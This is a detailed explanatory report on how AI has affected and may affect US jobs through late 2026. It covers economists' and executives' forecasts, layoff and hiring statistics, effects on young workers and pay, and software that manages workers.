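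In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. The statement, quoted in Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026), warned that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and that this "could" bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards. It received wide coverage, including in the New York Times.

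The signatories endorsed a possibility, which is much easier to agree on than a forecast. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a prominent sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, signed the statement, and so did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the four organisers, Anton Korinek, was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. The list of signatures also doesn't show how many economists would have refused to sign, so the statement is weaker evidence of what the profession expects than the Clark Center's poll.

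Economists have become more worried about AI's effect on jobs, according to *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, a New York Times article from April 2026 reprinted in the Oman Observer. Most academic economists have no direct financial stake in whether AI cuts jobs, but they tend to reason from earlier technologies, all of which left plenty of work for people. That approach has worked well so far, but it would lead them to the wrong conclusion if AI turned out to be different.

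### Forecasts in numbers

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people about both the direction and size of the economic changes they expected from AI. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They recruited economists through publications, conferences and university departments, and AI professionals from AI companies and think tanks. They also surveyed superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public from an online survey platform.

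About 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey. The sample had 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only two of the economists came from a list of Nobel laureates and other famous names.

Everyone forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. They also forecast the rate under a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and the public gave it 18%. The table shows the median forecasts.

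| Group | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI professionals | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The public expected labor force participation to fall by 0.6 percentage points by 2030, less than the 1.6 points the economists expected. Many people who tell pollsters that AI will reduce the number of jobs may therefore expect only a small reduction. However, the members of the public who made these forecasts weren't typical. They had signed up for online surveys and were willing to complete a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. The questionnaire also showed them historical data, and anyone who has just seen how slowly participation changes will hesitate to forecast a collapse.

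Much of the expected decline in labour force participation comes from the ageing of the population, not from AI. If AI progress is slow, the median economist expects participation of 61.5% in 2030, only half a percentage point above the overall forecast. That difference is about 1.4 million of the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. For 2050, the economists' forecasts for slow and rapid progress are 4.2 points apart, or about 11 million people.

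Those estimates are rough. With slow AI progress, the economists forecast a participation rate of 59.2% in 2050, well below the 62.1% that the Congressional Budget Office expects for the late 2040s, so the economists may have overestimated the effect of ageing. The participation rate also doesn't fall when people lose a job to AI and keep looking for another, since they are still part of the labour force.

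Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' probabilities for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from about 45% to 65%. As a group, the economists gave roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. Nobody in the survey has a proven record with questions like this. The superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, and that skill may not extend to the labour market of 2050.

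### Why economists disagree

The disagreement was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive. According to Karger and colleagues, standard economic models give no clear prediction of its effect on employment in the short run and predict no effect in the long run.

Automation displaces labour when a machine takes over people's tasks, so that the same output needs fewer hours of work. But it also lowers costs. If prices fall as a result, customers buy more of the product, which creates more of the work that the machine can't do. Customers who spend less on the product can spend the difference on other things, which creates work elsewhere. New technology also creates new tasks, and Chandar gives the examples of content moderation and rideshare driving.

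Suppose a firm has 100 workers who prepare 10,000 tax returns a year, and it charges $400 for each return. It brings in $4 million, or $40,000 per worker, and for simplicity labour is its only cost. AI then does half the work on each return, so each worker can prepare 200 a year instead of 100. If customers want no more returns than before, the firm needs only 50 workers.

Competition now halves the price to $200. If more people pay for help because of the lower price and demand rises to 15,000 returns, the firm needs 75 people. It would need all 100 if demand doubled, and more if demand rose further. In general, employment in an occupation grows only if demand for its output rises faster than output per worker.

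At 15,000 returns, 25 people have lost their jobs. But customers now spend $3 million on tax returns instead of $4 million. If they spend the other $1 million on restaurants and haircuts, and each $40,000 supports one job there too, that creates 25 jobs. Total employment would stay the same, although 25 tax preparers would have to find other work, perhaps in another town or for less pay. So an expert can expect AI to eliminate many jobs without expecting fewer jobs overall.

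The result changes if the AI supplier takes part of the savings. If it charges $50 per return and the price falls only to $250, customers who still buy 15,000 returns save $250,000 instead of $1 million, which supports about 6 new jobs instead of 25. The other $750,000 goes to the AI company, and the number of jobs it supports depends on how the company and its owners use it. Spending on services creates jobs quickly, while spending on chips and electricity probably employs fewer people per dollar.

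The example also assumes that people still do half the work. Economists call the tasks that only people can do "weak links" because they limit the rest of the process, which keeps human labour valuable. If AI later learned to do the other half of each tax return, demand could triple without creating any jobs for tax preparers.

The biggest question is whether people would still be better than AI at the new work. Chandar notes that demand for new and existing human work has so far outweighed displacement. But earlier machines did a narrow range of tasks, so displaced workers could move to the many tasks machines couldn't do. AI that learns new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people do could take the new jobs too. Iván Werning of MIT similarly wrote in the Clark Center's poll that earlier automation hadn't caused high overall unemployment but that this technology may be different.

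Guy Berger, a labour economist, is reasonably confident that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment, though he still expects many workers to face pay cuts and costly job changes. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) points out that forecasts that combine very fast growth with mass unemployment rarely explain what the extra output would be for.

### What executives plan

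Unlike economists and AI researchers, executives know what their own companies intend to do. Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta survey finance chiefs every quarter, and they added questions about AI in late 2025. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) reports 603 responses from this panel between 11 November and 16 December. The researchers then surveyed Duke alumni and members of other business networks, according to Duke University's *CFO Survey AI Dashboard*.

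Fortune (2026) reported that 44% of about 750 finance chiefs planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. But when the researchers scaled the planned cuts up to the whole economy, they came to about 502,000 of 125 million jobs, or 0.4%. If the companies planning cuts employ about 44% of workers, they intended to cut fewer than one job in a hundred on average. About half of the cuts would be in white-collar work.

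Companies expected AI to change the kinds of work they need more than the total number of people they employ. Finance chiefs forecast that routine clerical employment would fall by 2 percentage points by 2028 while the share of technical staff grew, according to HR Dive. The Richmond Fed found little evidence that AI had reduced companies' total employment or that companies expected it to in the near term.

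Executives' general predictions sound far more dramatic. In a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, 99% of executives expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years, according to TechSpot. That figure is the share of executives who expect cuts, not the size of the cuts, so it and the finance chiefs' 0.4% could easily both be accurate.

Executives have reasons to overstate or understate the job cuts they expect from AI. Investors may reward a company that promises savings from AI, while talk of job cuts can alarm its staff. Both incentives are weaker in a survey that doesn't publish companies' names. The finance chiefs' plans are therefore probably the best evidence for 2026, but they are weak evidence for 2030 because companies can't budget for software that doesn't exist yet.

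Companies may also hold back cuts until business is bad. In October 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would displace up to 9% of American workers during the transition and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank's economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs had held steady when the economy was growing and dropped in recessions. Across 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment.

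Goldman's estimate of the share of workers AI will displace rose from 6–7% in August 2025 to about 9%, or 15 million workers over a decade, by June 2026. The next revision should be as likely to go down as up, so it will be worth watching whether the estimate keeps rising. Even 9% over a decade is far below the average 20% chance that workers gave of losing their own job to generative AI within two years. Displaced workers also aren't necessarily out of work permanently. In June, Briggs described the same people as moving to new positions.

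If the layoffs depend on a recession, a year with few AI layoffs doesn't refute the forecast. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman considers them delayed. But this argument also makes the forecast hard to test, because Goldman can say the same after every year without a recession. When a recession does come, it will be hard to separate the jobs lost to AI from those that would have been lost anyway.

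### Amodei's warning and the pace of change

In the best-known forecast of heavy losses, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. With the labour force at its present size, unemployment at that level would mean roughly 10 to 28 million more unemployed people than in November 2026.

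The warning's two figures, half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost and unemployment of 10–20%, are not obviously consistent. Karger and colleagues put business and analytical jobs at about 20% of the labour force. Even if half of those were entry-level, losing half of the entry-level jobs would add about 5 points to unemployment, bringing it to around 9%. For unemployment to reach 10–20%, experienced staff or people in other kinds of work would also have to lose jobs, unless "white-collar" covers many more occupations.

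Anthropic sells AI to businesses, so a warning that AI can replace office staff also advertises its products. The warning may still be sincere, since it could lead to regulation that costs the company money. Amodei knows more than outsiders about Anthropic's unreleased models. That helps him judge what AI can do, but the forecast also depends on how quickly employers adopt it.

Many economists expect employers to act slowly. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists who expected only modest growth most often gave the reason that technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. An insurer that buys an AI system still has to reorganise its departments, decide who is liable for mistakes, and persuade regulators and customers. A better model speeds up only some of that work.

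Berger also expects the overall change to take years and probably decades, although some individual roles may change quickly. On this view, more of the disruption will come from new tasks and skills within existing roles than from shifts between roles. That would be much slower than the change Amodei described.

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, another organiser of the July statement, accepts that technologies have sometimes taken decades to raise productivity but doesn't expect AI to take that long. AI could raise it faster because it reaches companies as software, over connections they already have, and can help them reorganise. New companies can also build themselves around AI from the start and take business from older ones that adapt slowly, which would make the older companies' habits matter less.

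Low unemployment in late 2026 fits both views, because Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030. To reach the lower end of his range, unemployment would have to rise by about 6 points in under four years, more than it rose in the financial crisis of 2007–09.

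## What has happened to jobs so far

By December 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI had not noticeably reduced the total number of jobs in the United States. By most counts, the jobs lost to AI amounted to a fraction of 1% of the workforce. The clearest harm is to people in their early twenties trying to enter occupations where AI can do much of the work, though economists still disagree about how much of that harm AI caused.

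### Unemployment, hiring and layoffs

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate fell because the labour force shrank by about a million people. The number of employed people also fell, by about 120,000 to 163.6 million, according to the bureau's household survey.

Some economists expect AI to push people out of the workforce without making them unemployed, but other figures in the release make AI an unlikely explanation for the fall so far. The share of adults in the labour force has barely changed since January, so most of the fall came around the turn of the year, when the bureau normally updates its population estimates. Only 328,000 people had given up looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them. Among graduates aged 25 and over, who do much of the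 work that chatbots can help with, unemployment fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

The bureau also surveys employers, and the two surveys often give different results over a single year. Employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the 12 months before November, then cut 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak month to high interest rates and inflation, not AI.

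Layoffs are low, but so is hiring. In October, employers hired 5.4 million people and 5.2 million left or lost their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). There were 1.567 million layoffs, according to Carter's *Job Market* (2026). That is about 1% of all jobs, a rate near its historic low, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). The quit rate slipped to 2.1%, which suggests that workers weren't confident of finding something better. Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, Lichtenberg reports. Such a market is fairly safe for people who have a job and hard on those who need one, which matches the gap in the polls.

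In October, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields most exposed to AI. But one month of data is weak evidence of a trend, and employment in financial activities was still 129,000 below its May 2025 peak. AI could explain that decline, but so could high interest rates, which reduce demand for loans.

### How many employers use AI

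One reason for AI's small effect on employment may be that most employers don't use it yet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0% of American business establishments do, according to Census Bureau figures that Goldman Sachs tracks. Another measure is the share that expect to be using it within six months, which is 28.2%. Six months earlier, firms' own forecasts had pointed to about 22.7% by now, so adoption has gone slightly faster than they planned. (The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so older figures aren't comparable.)

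More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, while growth in its use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Large employers adopt AI more often, so the share of workers whose workplace uses it is higher than the share of workplaces that do. Kemp reports that 41% of employees told Gallup in February 2026 that their organisation had adopted AI.

The largest employers also show the clearest link between AI and job cuts. In AI-adopting organisations with at least 10,000 staff, 33% of employees said their employer was shrinking and 30% said it was growing. In organisations of the same size without AI, the figures were 23% and 36%. These comparisons don't account for other differences between the two groups. Technology companies are probably overrepresented among the adopters, and many of them hired heavily during the pandemic and have been cutting staff since.

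### What workers report

Very few laid-off workers blame AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words. Only 1% named AI or automation, James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*.

The 1% is closer to a minimum than a best estimate, because employers don't always give the real reason for a dismissal and workers may not know it. Many of those in Gallup's survey mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role. If a company gives half a team's work to software and calls the result a reorganisation, the people it dismisses will probably call it that too.

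James and Pendell also found that people who rarely or never used AI made up 62% of laid-off workers but only 50% of those in work. In the technology industry, workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more. The overall difference remained after Gallup accounted for age, education, industry and the time since the layoff. Frequent users are more afraid of losing their job to AI, but they seem less likely to have been laid off. This may be because using AI protects people or because employers cut roles that had little use for it, and Gallup's data can't show which.

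Jeff Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts, got a higher figure by asking workers directly. He commissioned YouGov to survey 1,250 employed adults online between 30 July and 4 August 2026. Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had taken a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% had received a promotion they thought was related to AI. Between 3% and 4% weren't sure.

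Dixon interviewed only people with a job, so he missed anyone who had lost one to AI and was still looking for work. Few people are unemployed, so including them would not change the result much. Three percent of employed Americans is about 4.9 million people. If a fifth of the 6.9 million unemployed had also lost their last job to AI, the share of the labour force affected would rise only to about 3.7%. The survey also excludes people who gave up and left the labour force, and nobody knows how many of them blame AI.

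A bigger problem is that 3% may be too high. It represents fewer than 40 respondents, all from a volunteer panel, where careless answers are known to be common. If 6% of the sample had picked one of the three answers at random, 2% would have said "yes" by chance. The result for new jobs looks doubtful too, since 6% of workers would be nearly 10 million people in jobs that AI created. Dixon's examples were data labellers and AI compliance specialists, and there can't be nearly that many of them. Some respondents probably counted any new job that involved AI.

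The table shows the main estimates as jobs a month. The Gallup figure is 1% of the 1.6 to 1.9 million layoffs in a typical month of 2026. The Dixon figure is 4.9 million job losses divided by the 43 months from January 2023 to July 2026. The last two rows come from employers' announcements and a statistical estimate.

| Source | What it measures | Jobs a month |
|---|---|---|
| James and Pendell | Layoffs that workers attribute mainly to AI | 16,000–19,000 |
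| Dixon | Jobs that people now in work say they lost to AI | about 114,000 |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Cuts that employers attribute to AI, January–November 2026 | about 13,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | Net reduction in jobs in industries affected by AI, as of June 2026 | about 11,000 |

Three of the four figures are close together, but they measure different things, so they don't confirm one another. Dixon's figure is so far from the rest that it needs to be repeated with a random sample that includes people without jobs. Even if it is correct, it amounts to about 7% of all layoffs.

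### What employers announce

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff, tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). From January through November, they announced 692,510 cuts, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

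Job cuts blamed on AI rose while total announced cuts fell. Challenger counted 142,393 cuts blamed on AI from January to November, according to a Chinese news report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than a year earlier. Challenger has counted 214,218 such cuts since it began tracking them separately in 2023.

The 21% is a share of announced job cuts, and most employers who lay people off never announce it. Cuts attributed to AI amount to less than 1% of the roughly 18 million layoffs in the country in 2026.

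The monthly count also swings too sharply to measure what AI can do, from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large companies can cause such swings. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. That month, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had the most of any state. Much of the November jump may therefore come from a single plan that will take years to carry out.

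Some companies probably blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A company that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Critics call this "AI washing", and Briefly's summary of a *Fortune* article mentions the suspicion. Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even when AI doesn't do the work of the people they lay off. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said in April that, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles".

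Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts many of the claims because there is little evidence that AI has made workplaces more productive. Kemp's results are less negative, since 65% of employees in AI-adopting organisations said it had improved their productivity. But only about one in ten strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked, and helping each employee write faster is usually not enough to replace staff. One way to judge an announcement is to check whether it specifies the tasks that AI will take over. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that both Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast want employers' plans to specify these tasks.

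Announcements can also miss job losses that AI caused, because they leave out vacancies that employers choose not to fill and teams that shrink as people leave. Some companies may avoid mentioning AI because it upsets staff and customers. Amazon cut more than 30,000 positions between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but gave bureaucracy as the reason. Outsiders can't tell how many of those cuts AI made possible.

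Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports Andy Challenger's observation that consumer goods makers and insurers, not only technology companies, were now citing AI for job cuts. November's announcements may be more informative than earlier ones because these two industries hired less aggressively than technology companies during the pandemic, which makes over-hiring a weaker explanation for their cuts. But they have other reasons to save money. In November, employers blamed a third of all cuts on market and economic conditions, and 28% on AI.

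### Young workers

Payroll records show whom companies employ, so they don't depend on the reasons companies give. The best-known study of these records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses data from ADP, the country's largest provider of payroll software. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 16% relative to that of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. In the August 2026 revision, with data up to June, the gap was 19%.

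The 19% is the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If each group of occupations had employed 100 of them in 2022 and the less exposed group now employed 110, the exposed group would employ 89, which is 19% fewer. Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

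One rival explanation is that interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made borrowing more expensive and led many companies to hire less. To allow for this, the 2025 version compared workers within the same firms. If a bank stops hiring because of interest rates, it should take on fewer young people in both exposed and less exposed occupations, so comparing the two groups removes the effect. This method fails only if high rates make a firm cut young programmers more than young receptionists. The 2026 revision therefore also adjusted for how sensitive different jobs were to interest rates, and the gap remained.

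The gap also remained when technology firms and computer occupations were left out, which counts against another explanation, that technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. Adjusting for remote work did not remove it either. The gap was larger where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with a task. Neither interest rates nor over-hiring would obviously produce that pattern.

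Other checks were less favourable, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not proof of cause. The gap shrinks when they compare workers with similar education. Exposed jobs mostly go to graduates, so anything else that hurts young graduates could look like an effect of AI. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was available, so AI can't have caused that part. The pattern is weaker in national surveys than among ADP's clients, who may not be typical employers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers found less hiring of young exposed workers in both the United States and Britain from 2022. That supports the pattern, but ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year, so the timing again suggests AI isn't the whole explanation.

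Two studies of recent graduates appear to contradict each other. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment soon after graduation had fallen by 5 percentage points for people whose degree subjects were most exposed to AI. Their earnings had fallen by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Their unemployment also hadn't risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people who hadn't been to college. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly 2 points higher, but there was still no significant rise.

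Both can be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons cover all recent graduates. If a fifth of them studied the most exposed subjects and employment in that group fell by 5 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by only 1 point, which is hard to detect in a general survey. A computing graduate who takes a lower-paid job in a shop also counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also checked whether unemployment in 2026 rose more in occupations exposed to AI or suited to remote work, and found some evidence only for remote work.

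If AI's main effect is on hiring, layoff statistics will mostly miss it. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), tracks AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims. Claims data are available quickly and cover the whole state, but people normally need previous earnings to qualify, so someone who graduates and never finds a first job doesn't appear in them.

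### The whole labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale University measures how fast the mix of occupations is changing. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in occupations it can automate should be shrinking. The lab's researchers reported in an article for Brookings that the mix had remained broadly stable over the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. It was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI was in wide use, according to findings reprinted in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Occupations more exposed to AI did not have worse trends in employment or unemployment.

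The lab compares the period since AI's arrival with the years when computers and the internet spread through workplaces. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the lab's June 2026 update again found no link between AI use and employment, though the change since AI's arrival was somewhat sharper than with those earlier technologies.

This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. If one worker in twelve in an exposed occupation is aged 22 to 25, and their number falls by 19%, the occupation shrinks by only 1.6%, which would barely alter the national mix of occupations. The method also can't detect losses that shrink every occupation at the same rate, because the mix stays the same. But total employment hasn't collapsed, so the method can't have missed large losses of this kind.

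Some occupations exposed to AI are growing. A Pew Research Center analysis, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), found that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations. Workers without a bachelor's degree accounted for much of the difference. Because exposure alone doesn't determine whether an occupation shrinks, a decline in any one occupation is harder to attribute to AI.

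Goldman Sachs is more willing than Yale to see an effect. In June it estimated that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, or 132,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of American jobs. Goldman sees losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In its latest figures, industries outside manufacturing that use more AI have had weaker job growth and higher unemployment. The relationship is statistically significant, but the industries differ in many other ways. Technology companies, for example, adopted AI early, but they were also among those that over-hired in the pandemic and suffered most from higher interest rates.

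The bank also found that people who lose a job in an exposed occupation need about five weeks longer to find another, and that workers aged 35 and over do worst, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. So young people suffer more from the lack of hiring, and older people more from layoffs when they happen. An early 2026 update from Yale had found no increase in how long people from highly exposed jobs stayed unemployed. Conditions may have worsened between the two studies, or the results may differ because of how each study defined the group.

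AI has also created jobs, mostly on building sites. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than if it had followed its normal trend since 2022. That is more than the 208,000 layoffs the bank counts as attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This doesn't prove a net gain, because the layoff count excludes hiring that never took place. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and few of the designers and call centre staff who lose work are likely to become electricians.

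### Customer service

Answering customers' questions is one of the things chatbots do best, so any effect on jobs should appear early in customer service. Goldman already counts it among the fields where AI is holding employment back. In ADP's payroll records, employment of the youngest customer service representatives has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones has held fairly steady or grown, according to SIEPR.

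Some of the decline among the young might be due to over-hiring during the pandemic, when online shopping grew quickly and retailers needed more people to deal with complaints. Customers have also been moving from phone calls to apps and websites for years, with or without AI, and companies have moved call centres abroad. Comparing young workers with older colleagues in the same job doesn't rule these explanations out, because an employer that needs fewer staff for any reason can stop hiring, and most beginners are young.

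### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is holding down pay but not reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) classifies 321 occupations by how much people actually use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the work involved. It then compares changes in pay and employment after 2023 between the high-use occupations and the others. General trends such as inflation or changes in interest rates affect both groups, so the comparison removes their effects unless they hit one group harder.

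They found no detectable effect on employment and a 6.7% decline in what they call real (inflation-adjusted) wage growth. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so the result seems to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, not that wage growth slowed by 6.7%. The lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most, at 10.7%, and top earners had no significant loss. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents lower pay as a possible reason some workers resist the technology.

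Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with fewer jobs for the young and little change in base pay. The employment results are easy to reconcile, because Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, where losses among people in their early twenties would barely change the total, and their data end in 2025. The pay results are harder to reconcile, because if companies hire fewer beginners, who earn the least, average pay in the occupation should rise rather than fall.

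The payroll study is more convincing on pay, because ADP records what individual workers earn. Edlich and Slok's high-use group contains only about 3.5% of American workers, so anything unusual in a few occupations could move the result. They report a loss of 24.3% for service workers, which is so large that something other than AI probably contributed. On employment, Slok's conclusion agrees with Yale's and with the national totals. But that doesn't rule out an effect, because one the size of Goldman's estimate, 11,000 jobs a month, would be far too small for this kind of study to detect.

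### Judging a forecast with no date

Quinnipiac didn't give a time frame when it asked whether AI would reduce job opportunities, so nothing that happened by December 2026 can prove the 70% wrong. But layoffs were close to a record low eight months after the poll, which counts against predictions of heavy losses within months.

The 70% could already be right, though by a very small margin, if "decrease" means fewer jobs than there would have been without AI. Total employment can still grow in that case. Goldman estimated that AI was removing 11,000 jobs a month in a year when employers added an average of 67,000 a month. But its estimate of extra data centre construction jobs rose by 107,000 between June and December, or about 18,000 a month, so AI may have added more jobs than it removed in those six months.

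"Job opportunities" could also mean vacancies, which rose from 4% of all jobs in December 2025, their lowest level in at least five years, to 4.6% in October 2026. But opportunities have almost certainly decreased for a 23-year-old who wants to be a programmer, whatever the cause. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation in the poll, and the forecast has come closest to being true for them.

These figures can't show whether respondents who were thinking of the 2030s were right. Three-quarters of American workplaces weren't using AI in late 2026, and the studies that end in 2025 measured the effects of much weaker systems than those workplaces could now buy.

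## Working for an AI boss

Only 15% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would take a job under an AI supervisor, but many people already work under software that does part of a supervisor's job. In experiments, some people worked as willingly for an automated manager as for a human one, though others felt they had lower status. New rules in Europe and California let software assign tasks and set schedules, and mainly limit its use in punishing and dismissing workers.

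### Who was willing

The table shows how different groups answered the supervisor question. The rest of each group gave no opinion.

| Group | Willing | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 15% | 80% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 20% | 75% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 11% | 84% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 12% | 85% |
| Over $200,000 | 13% | 85% |
| Gen Z | 18% | 82% |
| Millennials | 19% | 76% |
| Gen X | 12% | 83% |
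| Baby Boomers | 13% | 80% |
| Silent Generation | 7% | 78% |
| White-collar workers | 11% | 88% |
| Blue-collar workers | 16% | 81% |

Income made the clearest difference. People in the poorest households were the most willing to work for an AI boss, and income hardly mattered above $50,000. The pollsters didn't ask why, but poorer people may need work too urgently to turn down a job because of who runs it. They may also be more used to having a computer assign their shifts, or have had worse human bosses.

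The share of people willing to work for an AI boss, taken alone, overstates the difference between generations. Only 7% of the Silent Generation were willing, but 15% had no opinion, probably because most of them no longer expect to have a boss. Almost everyone in Gen Z had an opinion. More of them were willing, but 82% were unwilling, slightly more than in the Silent Generation.

White-collar workers use AI at work far more than blue-collar workers, but they were no more willing to have it as a supervisor. The 5-point gap is within the margin of error, since each group contained only about 300 people. Men and women were about equally willing (15% and 14%), as were Republicans and Democrats (16% and 12%), though both pairs differed a lot on whether AI will reduce job opportunities.

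The poll can't show whether willingness to work for an AI has risen or fallen since 2025, because the Quinnipiac University Poll's trend sheet has no earlier result for this question. Some coverage nevertheless described willingness as growing.

The question left out most of what a supervisor does, so the 80% who refused may have had different things in mind. One person may have imagined a program that could fire them, and another a job with nobody to talk to when a child is ill. The question also offered nothing in return for accepting an AI boss, so it measures how many people dislike the idea but not how strongly. The 37% of adults without a job, many of them retired, had nothing to lose by saying no.

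### How software manages people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate people's work. Some of this software uses AI, and some follows fixed rules.

In hotels, for example, a system called Amadeus HotSOS directs housekeepers, maintenance staff and others who serve guests, according to *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that draws on work by the UC Berkeley Labor Center. The system uses guest check-ins, service requests and sensor data to send workers instructions in real time. When conditions change, it reorders tasks and moves them between staff.

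Suppose a housekeeper starts the morning with a list of 14 rooms. At ten o'clock a family checks in early, and their room, ninth on the list, is still dirty. The software moves it to the top and sends the housekeeper the new order. Cleaning it first puts her behind on the others, so the software gives two of her rooms to a colleague who is ahead. A guest then reports a dripping tap, and the software sends that job to maintenance. No human supervisor made any of these decisions, although people chose the rules the software follows.

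Monitoring workers is a small step from giving them instructions, because a system that assigns tasks has to track when people finish them. Trackforce, which dispatches security guards to patrols and alarms, also checks that they complete tasks in the right order and alerts supervisors to delays. Monitoring becomes evaluation if the employer uses the records to set targets, rank staff or decide on bonuses.

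Mistakes become more serious at that stage. The committee's analysis cites a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score how safely people drove. When another car cut a driver off, the system lowered that driver's score, and some drivers lost a bonus. A supervisor in the van would have seen whose fault it was, but no company could put one in every van, so the alternative to the camera was probably customer complaints or no check at all.

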